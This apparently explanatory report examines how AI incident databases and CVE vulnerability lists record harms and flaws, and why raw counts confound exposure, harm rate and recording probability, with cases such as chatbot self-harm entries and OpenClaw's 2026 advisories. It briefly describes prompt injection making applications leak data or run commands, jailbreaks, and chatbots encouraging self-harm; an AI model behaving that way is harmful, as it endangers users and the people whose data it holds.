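# Inferring AI System Safety from Incident and Vulnerability Records under Uneven Scrutiny

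## What incident and vulnerability records count

Public incident databases record some of the cases in which an AI system harmed someone, and public vulnerability lists record some of the security flaws found in the software that AI systems run on. Little other evidence about the safety of AI systems in use comes from anyone but the developer.

An evaluator comparing two systems might find 60 recorded incidents for system A and 20 for system B. The lower count doesn't establish that B is safer, because B could still be five times as dangerous as A each time someone uses it. To see how, it helps to know what the records are and how an entry comes to exist.

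### The incident databases

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though each database sets its own criteria.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit. Contributors send in mostly news articles, and human editors turn them into entries. An entry, which the editors call an incident ID, is a short account of one event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to exclude an event if the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Editors file a later lawsuit or recall under the original event, so a long legal fight adds articles to an entry but does not raise the incident count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident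 Roundup*, put the latest entry number at 1,618 at the end of July 2026. The number of live entries is a little lower, because editors retire duplicates. The site's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) automatically monitors the news. Its software groups articles that seem to cover the same event, and a language model then labels the event an incident if an AI system led to harm, or a hazard if one plausibly could. In mid-November 2026 AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards together, so its headline total is not a count of harmful events. Hazards are a large part of it. Earlier in the year, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reported 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Recent hazards include a forecast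 that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to automation over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as independent of government and industry. It began as a private project on reputational risk, and it still records controversies over algorithms as well as harms. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled all three databases in September 2026 and removed duplicates. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016, which implies that AIAAIC holds over a thousand that the AIID lacks. AIM supplied another 6,129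 after the researchers screened out its hazards.

Entries do not correspond one-to-one with harms in any of these databases. The AIID has one entry for a woman in Guelph, Ontario, who reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake cryptocurrency scam, and one for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. AIM tends instead to count one event several times. Its software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a story that stays in the news for weeks can become several entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 entries. After they removed trend stories and duplicates, three individual cases remained.

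The AIID and AIM also define incidents differently. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as an incident under the AIID's rules, but would be a hazard under AIM's definitions because it hurt nobody.

### The vulnerability lists

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. The main public list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each disclosed flaw an identifier so that vendors and defenders can refer to the same one. The MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, runs the list with government money, and a network of authorised organisations issues the identifiers under the programme's rules. Each CVE record covers one flaw, however many machines have it. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, an introduction to the AIID published around the database's launch in 2020, reported that the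 CVE list had more than 141,000 entries. The list has grown by tens of thousands of entries every year since.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology builds the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) by importing CVE records and adding a severity score and a list of affected products to many of them. The NVD therefore grows with the CVE list, and an analyst who adds the two totals counts flaws twice.

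GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, publishes GitHub Security Advisories. Each advisory describes a flaw in a software package and lists the affected versions. The package's maintainers often write the advisory, and the flaw may lack a CVE identifier. GitHub's staff review some advisories and import others from the NVD without review, so the total depends heavily on whether it includes the unreviewed ones.

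### Events and flaws

An incident is an event that has happened, while a vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to one. Early on, the AIID's editors accumulated a backlog of reports that described dangers but no event. One described how slight changes to a street sign could fool machine-learning systems. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) decided that this was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness, and they created a separate category of "issues" for such reports.

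Many incidents involve no vulnerability. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. There was no attacker, and nobody would file a CVE record for it. Other incidents do involve a vulnerability. In May 2026, a flaw in Meta's AI support bot reportedly let people take over prominent Instagram accounts.

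Companies have more reason to share vulnerability records than incident records. McGregor (2026) observes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that governments and companies have cooperated on vulnerability data for decades because nearly everyone gains from it. A written account of harm, however, is evidence for a plaintiff, so the companies that understand a failure best are the most reluctant to document it, and outsiders have to do most of the recording. Consistent with this, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to US securities filings and found that the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of them.

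Neither count measures safety. A product may have a hundred CVE records because its makers looked hard for flaws and repaired them, while a rival's flaws remain undiscovered. The figures companies publish on misuse of their own services have the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. Incident counts also grow with use, so a system that nobody uses will have no incidents, however dangerous it is.

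### Three factors in one number

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha and colleagues both list the same three things that a raw incident count mixes together. Written as an identity, the relation is:

expected records = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Exposure is the amount of use or deployment in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, which is what most people want to know when they ask which system is safer. The recording probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in a given database. Multiplying exposure by the harm rate gives the expected number of harmful events, and multiplying that by the recording probability gives the expected number that the database records.

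Here is the evaluator's puzzle with the hidden numbers filled in.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100 million uses | 20 million uses |
| Harm rate | 2 per million uses | 10 per million uses |
| Harmful events | 200 | 200 |
| Recording probability | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Expected records | 60 | 20 |

A has three times the records and a fifth of the harm rate. The two systems have also done the same total amount of harm, 200 events each, which matters to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors but not to a buyer choosing which system to use. Dividing one column by the other shows where the threefold gap comes from:

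60 / 20 = (100 / 20) × (2 / 10) × (0.30 / 0.10) = 5 × 0.2 × 3 = 3

Only the middle term concerns danger, and it favours A. Greater use and closer watching outweigh it.

The evaluator sees only the 3 on the right-hand side, which could equally come from 1 × 3 × 1, where two systems have the same use and the same coverage but one is three times as dangerous. The counts can't distinguish these cases, and waiting longer wouldn't help, because after twice the time the counts would be about 120 and 40, with the same ratio. Chance is a smaller problem. If harms occur independently, a count with an expected value of 60 typically varies by about 8 (the square root of 60) and one of 20 by about 4.5, so a gap of 40 is very unlikely to be luck.

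The same problem affects comparisons of one system over time. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled.

Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. But they estimated that conversations in which users sought such support had grown from about 4 million to 12 million, and bad responses from about 2.4 million to 4 million. On those figures, exposure tripled and the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. By the identity, the number of entries per bad response must then have risen about 3.6 times to produce a sixfold rise in the count (3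 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the researchers' own uncertainty model gives only a 59% chance that exposure rose while the harm rate fell. Still, the raw count would suggest that chatbots were getting much worse, whereas the best available estimate is that the harm rate fell.

The identity assumes one record per recorded event, which is not true of the Discord entry or the 77 AIM matches. It also uses a single recording probability for a whole system, although some harms are far more likely to be recorded than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a discrete event to report. A system that mostly does slow harm will therefore have a low recording probability even if journalists watch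 it as closely as any other. Where the mix of harms differs, it is safer to apply the identity to each type of harm separately and add up the results.

The expected number of CVE records is the number of existing flaws times the probability that a flaw is recorded. Exposure and harm rate matter later, when estimating damage, because a flaw does damage only when someone exploits it on a machine in use.

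### Scrutiny and detection bias

Scrutiny is everything that raises the recording probability, including journalists, researchers, bounties for finding flaws, monitoring, and legal duties to report. It can change abruptly for reasons unrelated to the systems. About fifteen of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated media around an election there led him to read the local press and then work backwards through older stories. The count rose because an editor searched for harms that had already happened.

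Detection bias is error in a comparison caused by differences in how likely each system's harms are to be recorded. Missing records alone do not cause it. If A and B both had a recording probability of 0.10, each would have 20 records, or 0.2 per million uses for A and 1.0 for B. An evaluator who knew the exposures would then find the correct fivefold difference, even though 90% of the harms went unrecorded. With the actual probabilities, the recorded rates are 0.6 and 1.0, so B's rate appears to be 1.7 times A's instead of 5 times.

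Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than levels because a bias that stays constant cancels out when one compares two periods. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the bias in the AIID does not stay constant. Public attention to AI brings in more reports while use is growing, and individual incidents may attract less coverage later, as AI becomes routine. The 3.6-fold rise in the chatbot case fits the first half of that argument. Comparing companies is also difficult. Atherton and McGregor expect prominent firms and English-language reporting to be over-represented, and they warn researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure and an account of coverage bias.

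Dividing counts by use or deployment adjusts for exposure. Disproportionality analysis compares the mix of harms in each system's reports, which cancels out exposure and any scrutiny that falls equally on all of a system's harms. Corrections for unequal detection address the probability that a case is recorded. So does capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between lists of cases to estimate how many cases appear on none of them.

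## How an AI incident reaches a public database

The recording probability is a single number for a process that Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to notice the harm (detection) and see that an AI system had a part in it (attribution). Someone must make a record that survives (recording), and the record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database must then pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

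One of their examples could fail at every stage. A lender in a non-English-speaking country uses a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, so someone would have to compare many applicants to notice the pattern. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment may blame the bank's staff rather than a model. The lender's logs could show whether the model was responsible, but Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that logs may record too little, or someone may destroy them. No applicant can afford to sue, and the lender has no reason to publicise the problem. If a local newspaper did run the story, an AIID contributor would still have to come across it. Even then, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a statistical disparity with no identifiable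 decisions behind it as an "issue". In the example, the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

A fatal crash involving a self-driving car reaches a public database much more easily. Police respond, the car's role is usually obvious, a regulator investigates, reporters cover the story, and a collision is clearly within the database's scope.

### How the losses multiply

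Nobody has measured the pass rate at each filter. The rates below are invented, and start from 1,000 harmful events.

| Filter | Pass rate | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 800 |
| Attribution | 70% | 560 |
| Recording | 80% | 448 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 224 |
| Capture | 60% | 134 |
| Scope | 90% | 121 |

The database records 12% of the events, even though no filter removes more than half of those that reach it. Small differences between systems also compound across the filters. System A's recording probability of 0.30 corresponds to an average pass rate of about 82% at each filter, and system B's probability of 0.10 corresponds to about 68%.

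Each rate in the table is a share of the events that passed the filters before it. An analyst who instead estimated each of the six rates across all harms and multiplied them could badly underestimate the share of harms that reach the database, because the same traits help an event pass several filters. Suppose half of all harms pass each filter 95% of the time and the other half pass each one 40% of the time. The average rate is 67.5%, and multiplying six of those gives 9%. The true share is 37%, because nearly three quarters of the first half pass all six filters. The first half also supplies more than 99% of the entries, so someone reading the database would see little evidence of the second half.

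### What the press picks up

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms that reach a public database most easily are sudden, dramatic and novel, clearly involve AI, and have victims who are vocal, well-resourced and English-speaking. A typical case is a US chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral until the company has to comment. Algorithmic bias that leads to a lawsuit has a middling chance of being recorded, because the court keeps a file but someone has to sue first. Harms that are slow, private or spread thinly over many people mostly go unrecorded.

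Journalists make much of this selection. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched AIM for US entries from January 2023 to July 2024 that listed workers as affected, and found 600. The entries were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and 70% of those in that sector concerned future threats. Hollywood's strikes over AI had received heavy coverage, and Ledford warns that a database built on news can over-represent heavily covered sectors, regardless of their actual exposure to harm.

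Coverage also varies by outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified the AI risks in English-language articles from six countries. Israeli and Indian outlets gave a much smaller share of their coverage to socioeconomic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks. The researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of 178,172 articles, partly because of paywalls, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, a database that drew on different newspapers would probably show a different mix of harms.

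Journalists' interests also change. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the AIID's articles by subject and found that robot accidents were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then faded. They attribute this to journalists turning first to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and then, after ChatGPT's release, to generative AI. They also found a dip in articles in 2022, which they attribute to the AIID's data collection rather than to fewer incidents.

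Total coverage can rise while each incident's chance of coverage falls. If newspapers report 100 of 1,000 harms in one year and 200 of 10,000 a few years later, the number of stories doubles, but the chance that any one harm is reported drops from 10% to 2%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that both attention and under-reporting are growing in the AIID, and that under-reporting has by far the larger effect, but it offers no measurement. The chatbot figures in the previous section point the other way, perhaps because chatbot-related suicide was still new enough in 2025 for each case to make the news.

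After a story is published, the AIID depends on a small group of people to submit it, so what they read affects its incident count. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent in a single report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most prolific were current or former AIID editors.

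### Companies that look for harm

The company that runs an AI system can often see harms that journalists never hear about, but it rarely gives the databases its own account. Since 2023, the AIID's editors have tagged public responses from the developers and deployers involved in incidents. Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8% of new incidents.

When a company looks for harm and publishes the results, its record gets worse. One of the AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm exists because OpenAI published a figure for how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. As of May 2026 there was no comparable figure for Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot, so editors had nothing to enter. A reader who judged the two companies by their entries would penalise OpenAI for measuring the problem.

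Companies' own published totals have the same bias. A company that halves its violations while doubling its detection rate will report the same number as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses several such totals, including account bans and reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, and lists further problems with them. The totals mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented, and the criteria for counting change. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. The removal would have accounted for more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, so the paper excludes it. Anthropic made no reports to the clearinghouse in 2023, which is weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

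### What counts as one entry

An AIID editor who receives a story must decide whether it describes a new incident. If the event is new but involves the same system as an earlier incident, with a similar cause and similar harm, Atherton and McGregor's guide lets the editor file it as a "variant" of that incident instead of creating another one. Paeth and colleagues explain that variants are needed because a chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands of people even if it seldom errs, and no editorial team could write an entry for each. As a result, the hundredth similar failure of a popular product may leave its incident count unchanged.

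The amount covered by a single AIID entry varies, partly because the sources vary. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, while another entry covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The AIID has one entry for the entire Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that each family's ordeal could count as a separate incident, and that it is unclear when the harm began or ended.

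The guide's rule on campaigns can raise the count instead. A disinformation campaign can have an entry, and so can a single deepfake within it, if the deepfake is independently documented and useful to find. Company totals can also change without any new event, because editors sometimes find that two names refer to the same organisation and merge them.

Mengesha and colleagues' search for cases of chatbots and self-harm shows how much depends on these decisions. They used a language model to find matching entries and estimate how many harms each AIID entry described, then inspected the matches.

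| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| AIM: individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID: individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIID: assessed harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |

Only six of the twelve AIID entries for 2025 concern individual people. Three others report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The remaining three cover whole populations: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, which offers chatbot personas; OpenAI's figure for users with signs of suicidal thinking; and an assessment of personas apparently designed to promote suicide and other harms. The OpenAI and persona entries account for almost all of the assessed total, which is doubtful even as a rough estimate because users who show signs of suicidal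 thinking have not necessarily received harmful replies.

Under the October 2026 edition of the AIID guide, editors should by default exclude both failures confined to testing and aggregate claims that nobody can trace to particular events. An editor who applied those defaults strictly might have kept only the six individual cases.

Most of AIM's 77 matches were duplicates or general articles, and the three distinct cases among them involved four people. When the researchers compared the two databases, AIM held about six times as many incidents as the AIID but yielded half as many individual cases. The two searches used somewhat different filters, however.

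Both databases show a threefold increase when the search is restricted to individual cases. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because one more case in 2024 would have cut the increase to twofold in the AIID and 1.5-fold in AIM. The cases are also a tiny fraction of the estimated 4 million bad responses in 2025.

### What legal reporting duties add

Laws that oblige companies to report incidents could replace some of this dependence on the press. Four provisions matter most for AI developers.

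| Provision | Who must report | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Largely from December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | State emergency services office | January 2026 |
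| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers | State government | January 2027 |

The EU has delayed its obligations for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's Council gave final approval to the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, on 29 June 2026. The European Parliament's summary gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products as safety components. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so its reporting duty may formally apply already. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty covers few systems, if any, until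 those rules take effect.

None of the four provisions requires anyone to publish the individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports trigger separate investigations in different parts of the system, with no mandate to combine or share them. The Omnibus brings some of them together. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended Act makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and the office will receive serious incident reports. California's emergency services office must produce an annual summary from 2027, but it will anonymise and aggregate the incidents, so nobody will be able to add them to a particular system's record. Reported incidents will mostly reach public databases through leaks or investigations that become public.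 Crashes of automated vehicles are an exception, because the US road safety regulator publishes the reports that companies must file.

The duties are also narrow. The two state laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes China, whose 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government. The two sources seem to disagree about whether illegal content is an incident.

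Even a broad reporting duty covers only problems the company knows about. If the lender with the biased credit model were in the EU, it might have to report the problem after December 2027, but only once someone had noticed the pattern. For this reason, Wei and Heim recommend taking reports from many kinds of people. They cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute.

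Publishing the confidential reports would fill gaps in the databases but also create a new detection bias. The few developers covered by the state laws would gain entries relative to everyone else, even if their systems were no more dangerous than before.

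## How a software flaw becomes a CVE record

Software flaws reach the CVE list by a more formal route than AI incidents, most of which reach a public database because a journalist wrote about them. Someone examines the software, finds a flaw and reports it, usually to the product's owner. If the owner accepts the report, an authorised issuer assigns an identifier and publishes a record. Each of these steps is more likely to happen for some products than for others, for reasons that may have little to do with how many flaws the products contain.

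### Looking, finding and reporting

Anyone can read open-source code and search it for flaws. Outsiders usually have to test a closed product without seeing its code, so they will tend to find fewer of its flaws even if it has just as many.

Money also influences which flaws people look for. Many companies pay bounties to people who report flaws, and *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that AI vendors more often paid high rewards for AI-related flaws than for conventional ones. But 36% of the vendors offered no channel for reporting flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in one of their products may publish it without warning the vendor or give up on reporting it.

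Thorough testing by a company lowers its count of CVE records if done before release, but can raise it if done afterward. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect in August, advise issuers not to assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A flaw that a company fixes before release therefore leaves no record, while the same flaw could get one if found after release.

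AI companies may soon influence which products get attention. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms on which leading AI developers can issue CVE identifiers for flaws they find in other people's software. It recommends that they concentrate on products that are widely used, have unresponsive suppliers, or come from makers that do not issue their own identifiers. Those products will probably gain records even if they have no more flaws than other products.

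### Acceptance and publication

The owner of a product is often authorised to issue CVE identifiers, and the rules give the issuer closest to the product the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that issuer refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another issuer to assign the identifier. If the flaw is not yet public and the owner denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must use a dispute procedure. Owners who readily acknowledge flaws will therefore accumulate records faster than owners who dispute them.

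Some owners also lack the time to fix flaws. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared several programmes that report flaws to software maintainers. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the flaws. The operators of Google's Big Sleep, an AI system, send fewer and more carefully selected reports, and maintainers had fixed 82 of 87 flaws. The programmes differ in their targets and the quality of their reports, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. An issuer can assign an identifier before a fix exists, but finders commonly give an owner 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Records can therefore appear months after a flaw is discovered, especially in projects with few maintainers.

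Some flaws never become public. The rules forbid issuers from assigning an identifier to a flaw they don't intend to disclose, unless someone else has disclosed it or is about to. An owner who finds a flaw and fixes it without disclosing it adds nothing to the product's count of CVE records.

### One flaw or several

Analysts who agree on what is wrong with a product may still disagree on how many CVE records it should have. The CVE Program's main test is whether a programmer could fix one flaw without fixing the other. Errors that cause harm only in combination share an identifier, while errors that need separate fixes get separate identifiers, even if the same programmer made the same mistake twice. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one identifier, so a flaw in a library adds one record however many products include it.

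Suppose two programs each connect to 15 messaging services, and both fail to check properly who sent a message. The first program uses one piece of code to check senders for all the services, so its mistake gets one CVE record. The second has separate code for each service, so the same mistake can produce 15 records, even though an attacker may be able to do much the same things to both programs.

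Issuers also have some discretion. If they can't tell whether two problems need separate fixes, they should assign one identifier, but if they can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code, they should assign two. When a fix is incomplete, they can treat what remains as a new flaw or keep the old identifier. They can also merge or split records later. Changes to the rules apply only to new records, so comparing an old product with a new one may mean comparing records issued under different rules.

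### Hosted services and model behaviour

Many AI products run on their owner's servers, and customers reach them through a website or an app. Under the CVE rules, issuers may not refuse an identifier solely because a flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system, and records that concern only hosted services have a special tag. However, the rules recommend disclosure mainly when a flaw could cause significant harm or when someone other than the owner needs to act or assess the risk. Once the owner has repaired its servers, customers often have nothing to install.

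OpenAI's policy is generally to assign CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, such as desktop apps, but not to problems on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers only flaws found outside the company's standard internal security processes, so OpenAI does not commit to creating records for flaws its own staff find. An outsider could ask another issuer for an identifier once a server flaw became public. But OpenAI asks finders to keep flaws confidential until it has a solution, and by then they may have little reason to request one.

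A policy like OpenAI's could greatly lower a product's count of CVE records. An AI service might have 40 security flaws, 38 on its servers and two in its desktop app, and an open-source rival might have 40 in code that users download. If outsiders found them all, the service would normally get two records under OpenAI's policy, while the rival could get 40. Such a policy would normally exclude even serious server-side flaws, such as the one in Meta's AI support bot that reportedly let people take over Instagram accounts.

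Most undesired behaviour by an AI model falls outside the rules' definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or to violate its security policy. A chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm may cause an incident, but it has not given an attacker access to anything. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) makes a similar point about reports of biased models, and proposes adapting the disclosure process to cover any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended scope.

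Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, are harder to classify. The CVE rules don't mention them, but under those rules, being able to bypass an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or limiting attacks is not normally a vulnerability. An issuer could reasonably apply that to a model's safety filters. OpenAI's policy explicitly excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* found that vendors' policies treated jailbreaks as in scope only 27% of the time, hallucinations 17% of the time, and prompt injection 71% of the time. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. This can make an application leak data or run commands, which fits the definition of a vulnerability much better.

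Some people in the field think that models should not have CVE records. NVIDIA argues that susceptibility to attacks such as adversarial queries is a property of machine learning in general, and that the records should cover the frameworks and applications around a model, where there is something specific to fix. According to minutes of the CVE Board, a working group on AI also concluded that most problems arise in the applications. This approach is sensible for a list meant to help people repair software, but it means that a closed AI service could have hardly any CVE records even if it were easy to jailbreak and often gave dangerous advice.

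### The surge of 2026

The CVE list grew much faster in 2026 than forecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported forecasts of 50,000 and about 70,000 new records for the year. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 by the end of October, up from 39,638 in the same ten months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

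The total rises with the recording probability as well as the number of flaws, and there is good evidence that this probability increased sharply. The increase in the total therefore doesn't show that software became more than twice as bad.

The age of the flaws is part of that evidence. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the vulnerable code, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Programmers made those mistakes in 2016 or earlier, so their discovery can't mean that new code got worse. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3% of the others, so it is unclear how far this holds for software in general.

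Among records that name a finder, the number of distinct finders also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. Some of these newcomers may have found flaws that existing researchers would have found anyway, but so many newcomers very likely raised the recording probability.

Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier, while third parties, such as independent researchers and bounty programmes, published 1.6 times as many. Between 2019 and 2025, the number from vendors and projects had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year. Six issuers accounted for two thirds of the total increase: GitHub, the security company VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft. A product's count might therefore have jumped in 2026 mainly because of who issues its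 records.

Software may still have gotten worse. Companies released a great deal of new code in 2026, much of it written by AI, and some of that code may have had more flaws than earlier code. Researchers can't tell from the total how much of the rise came from new mistakes and how much from the discovery of old ones. They would need to know when each flaw entered the code and how much code was written in each period.

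How much AI contributed to the search is also uncertain. An AI system is listed as the finder in 268 records from 2025 and 2,290 from January to October 2026. That increase of about 2,000 is 4% of the overall rise of 50,111. The true share is probably much higher, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and a person who used an AI tool may take sole credit. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the vendors' sudden growth reflects AI searches of their own code. Three vendors support this view by reporting that they shipped many times more fixes after such searches, but the records rarely mention the tool. Even a complete list of AI finds would not be enough to determine how many extra records AI produced, because people would eventually have found some of the same flaws.

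The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-enabled discovery in July, where several speakers warned against treating the growth in published flaws as a growth in danger. Jerry Gamblin, who made the higher of the two forecasts, pointed out that the list exists to name flaws. Robert Hansen, another speaker, said that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number that attackers use.

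### OpenClaw and LangChain

OpenClaw has the most striking record of any AI product in 2026. It is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, where it can execute commands, manage files and send messages for the user. Its developer released it under another name in November 2025, and it became extremely popular after its relaunch as OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, 2026. IBM noted that flaws in OpenClaw were being disclosed faster than they were being assigned CVE identifiers, so the apparent number of flaws depended on which list one read and when.

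| Date in 2026 | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Advisories | 73 |
| 15 April | Advisories | 470 |
| 6 May | CVE records | 413 |
| 23 September | Advisories reviewed by GitHub | 629 |

The last figure comes from *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026), which found that OpenClaw had more reviewed advisories than any other project on GitHub. TensorFlow, a long-established machine-learning library, came second with 421.

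A few finders had a large effect on OpenClaw's total. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, reported that the security company AISLE's AI-based system had found 15 of the first 73 flaws. Fort co-founded AISLE and was advertising its work, but the advisories publicly credit their finders, so others can check the figure. *OpenClaw is Cooked* (flyingpenguin, 2026), a hostile blog post, argues from the credits that one person with an automated tool produced the 39 advisories that appeared on a single day in April. The post also reports that VulnCheck had issued 376 of the 413 CVE records.

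The pace of disclosure also changed too quickly for code quality to be the main reason. Suwansathit and colleagues' figures show about 4 advisories a day up to February 16, then 12 or 13 a day for the rest of February, and 5 a day from then to mid-April. The project was adding code quickly, but its code is unlikely to have become three times as flawed in mid-February and then recovered. More probably, researchers searched harder or the project published a backlog. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw became a highly visible target before it had a mature process for handling reports.

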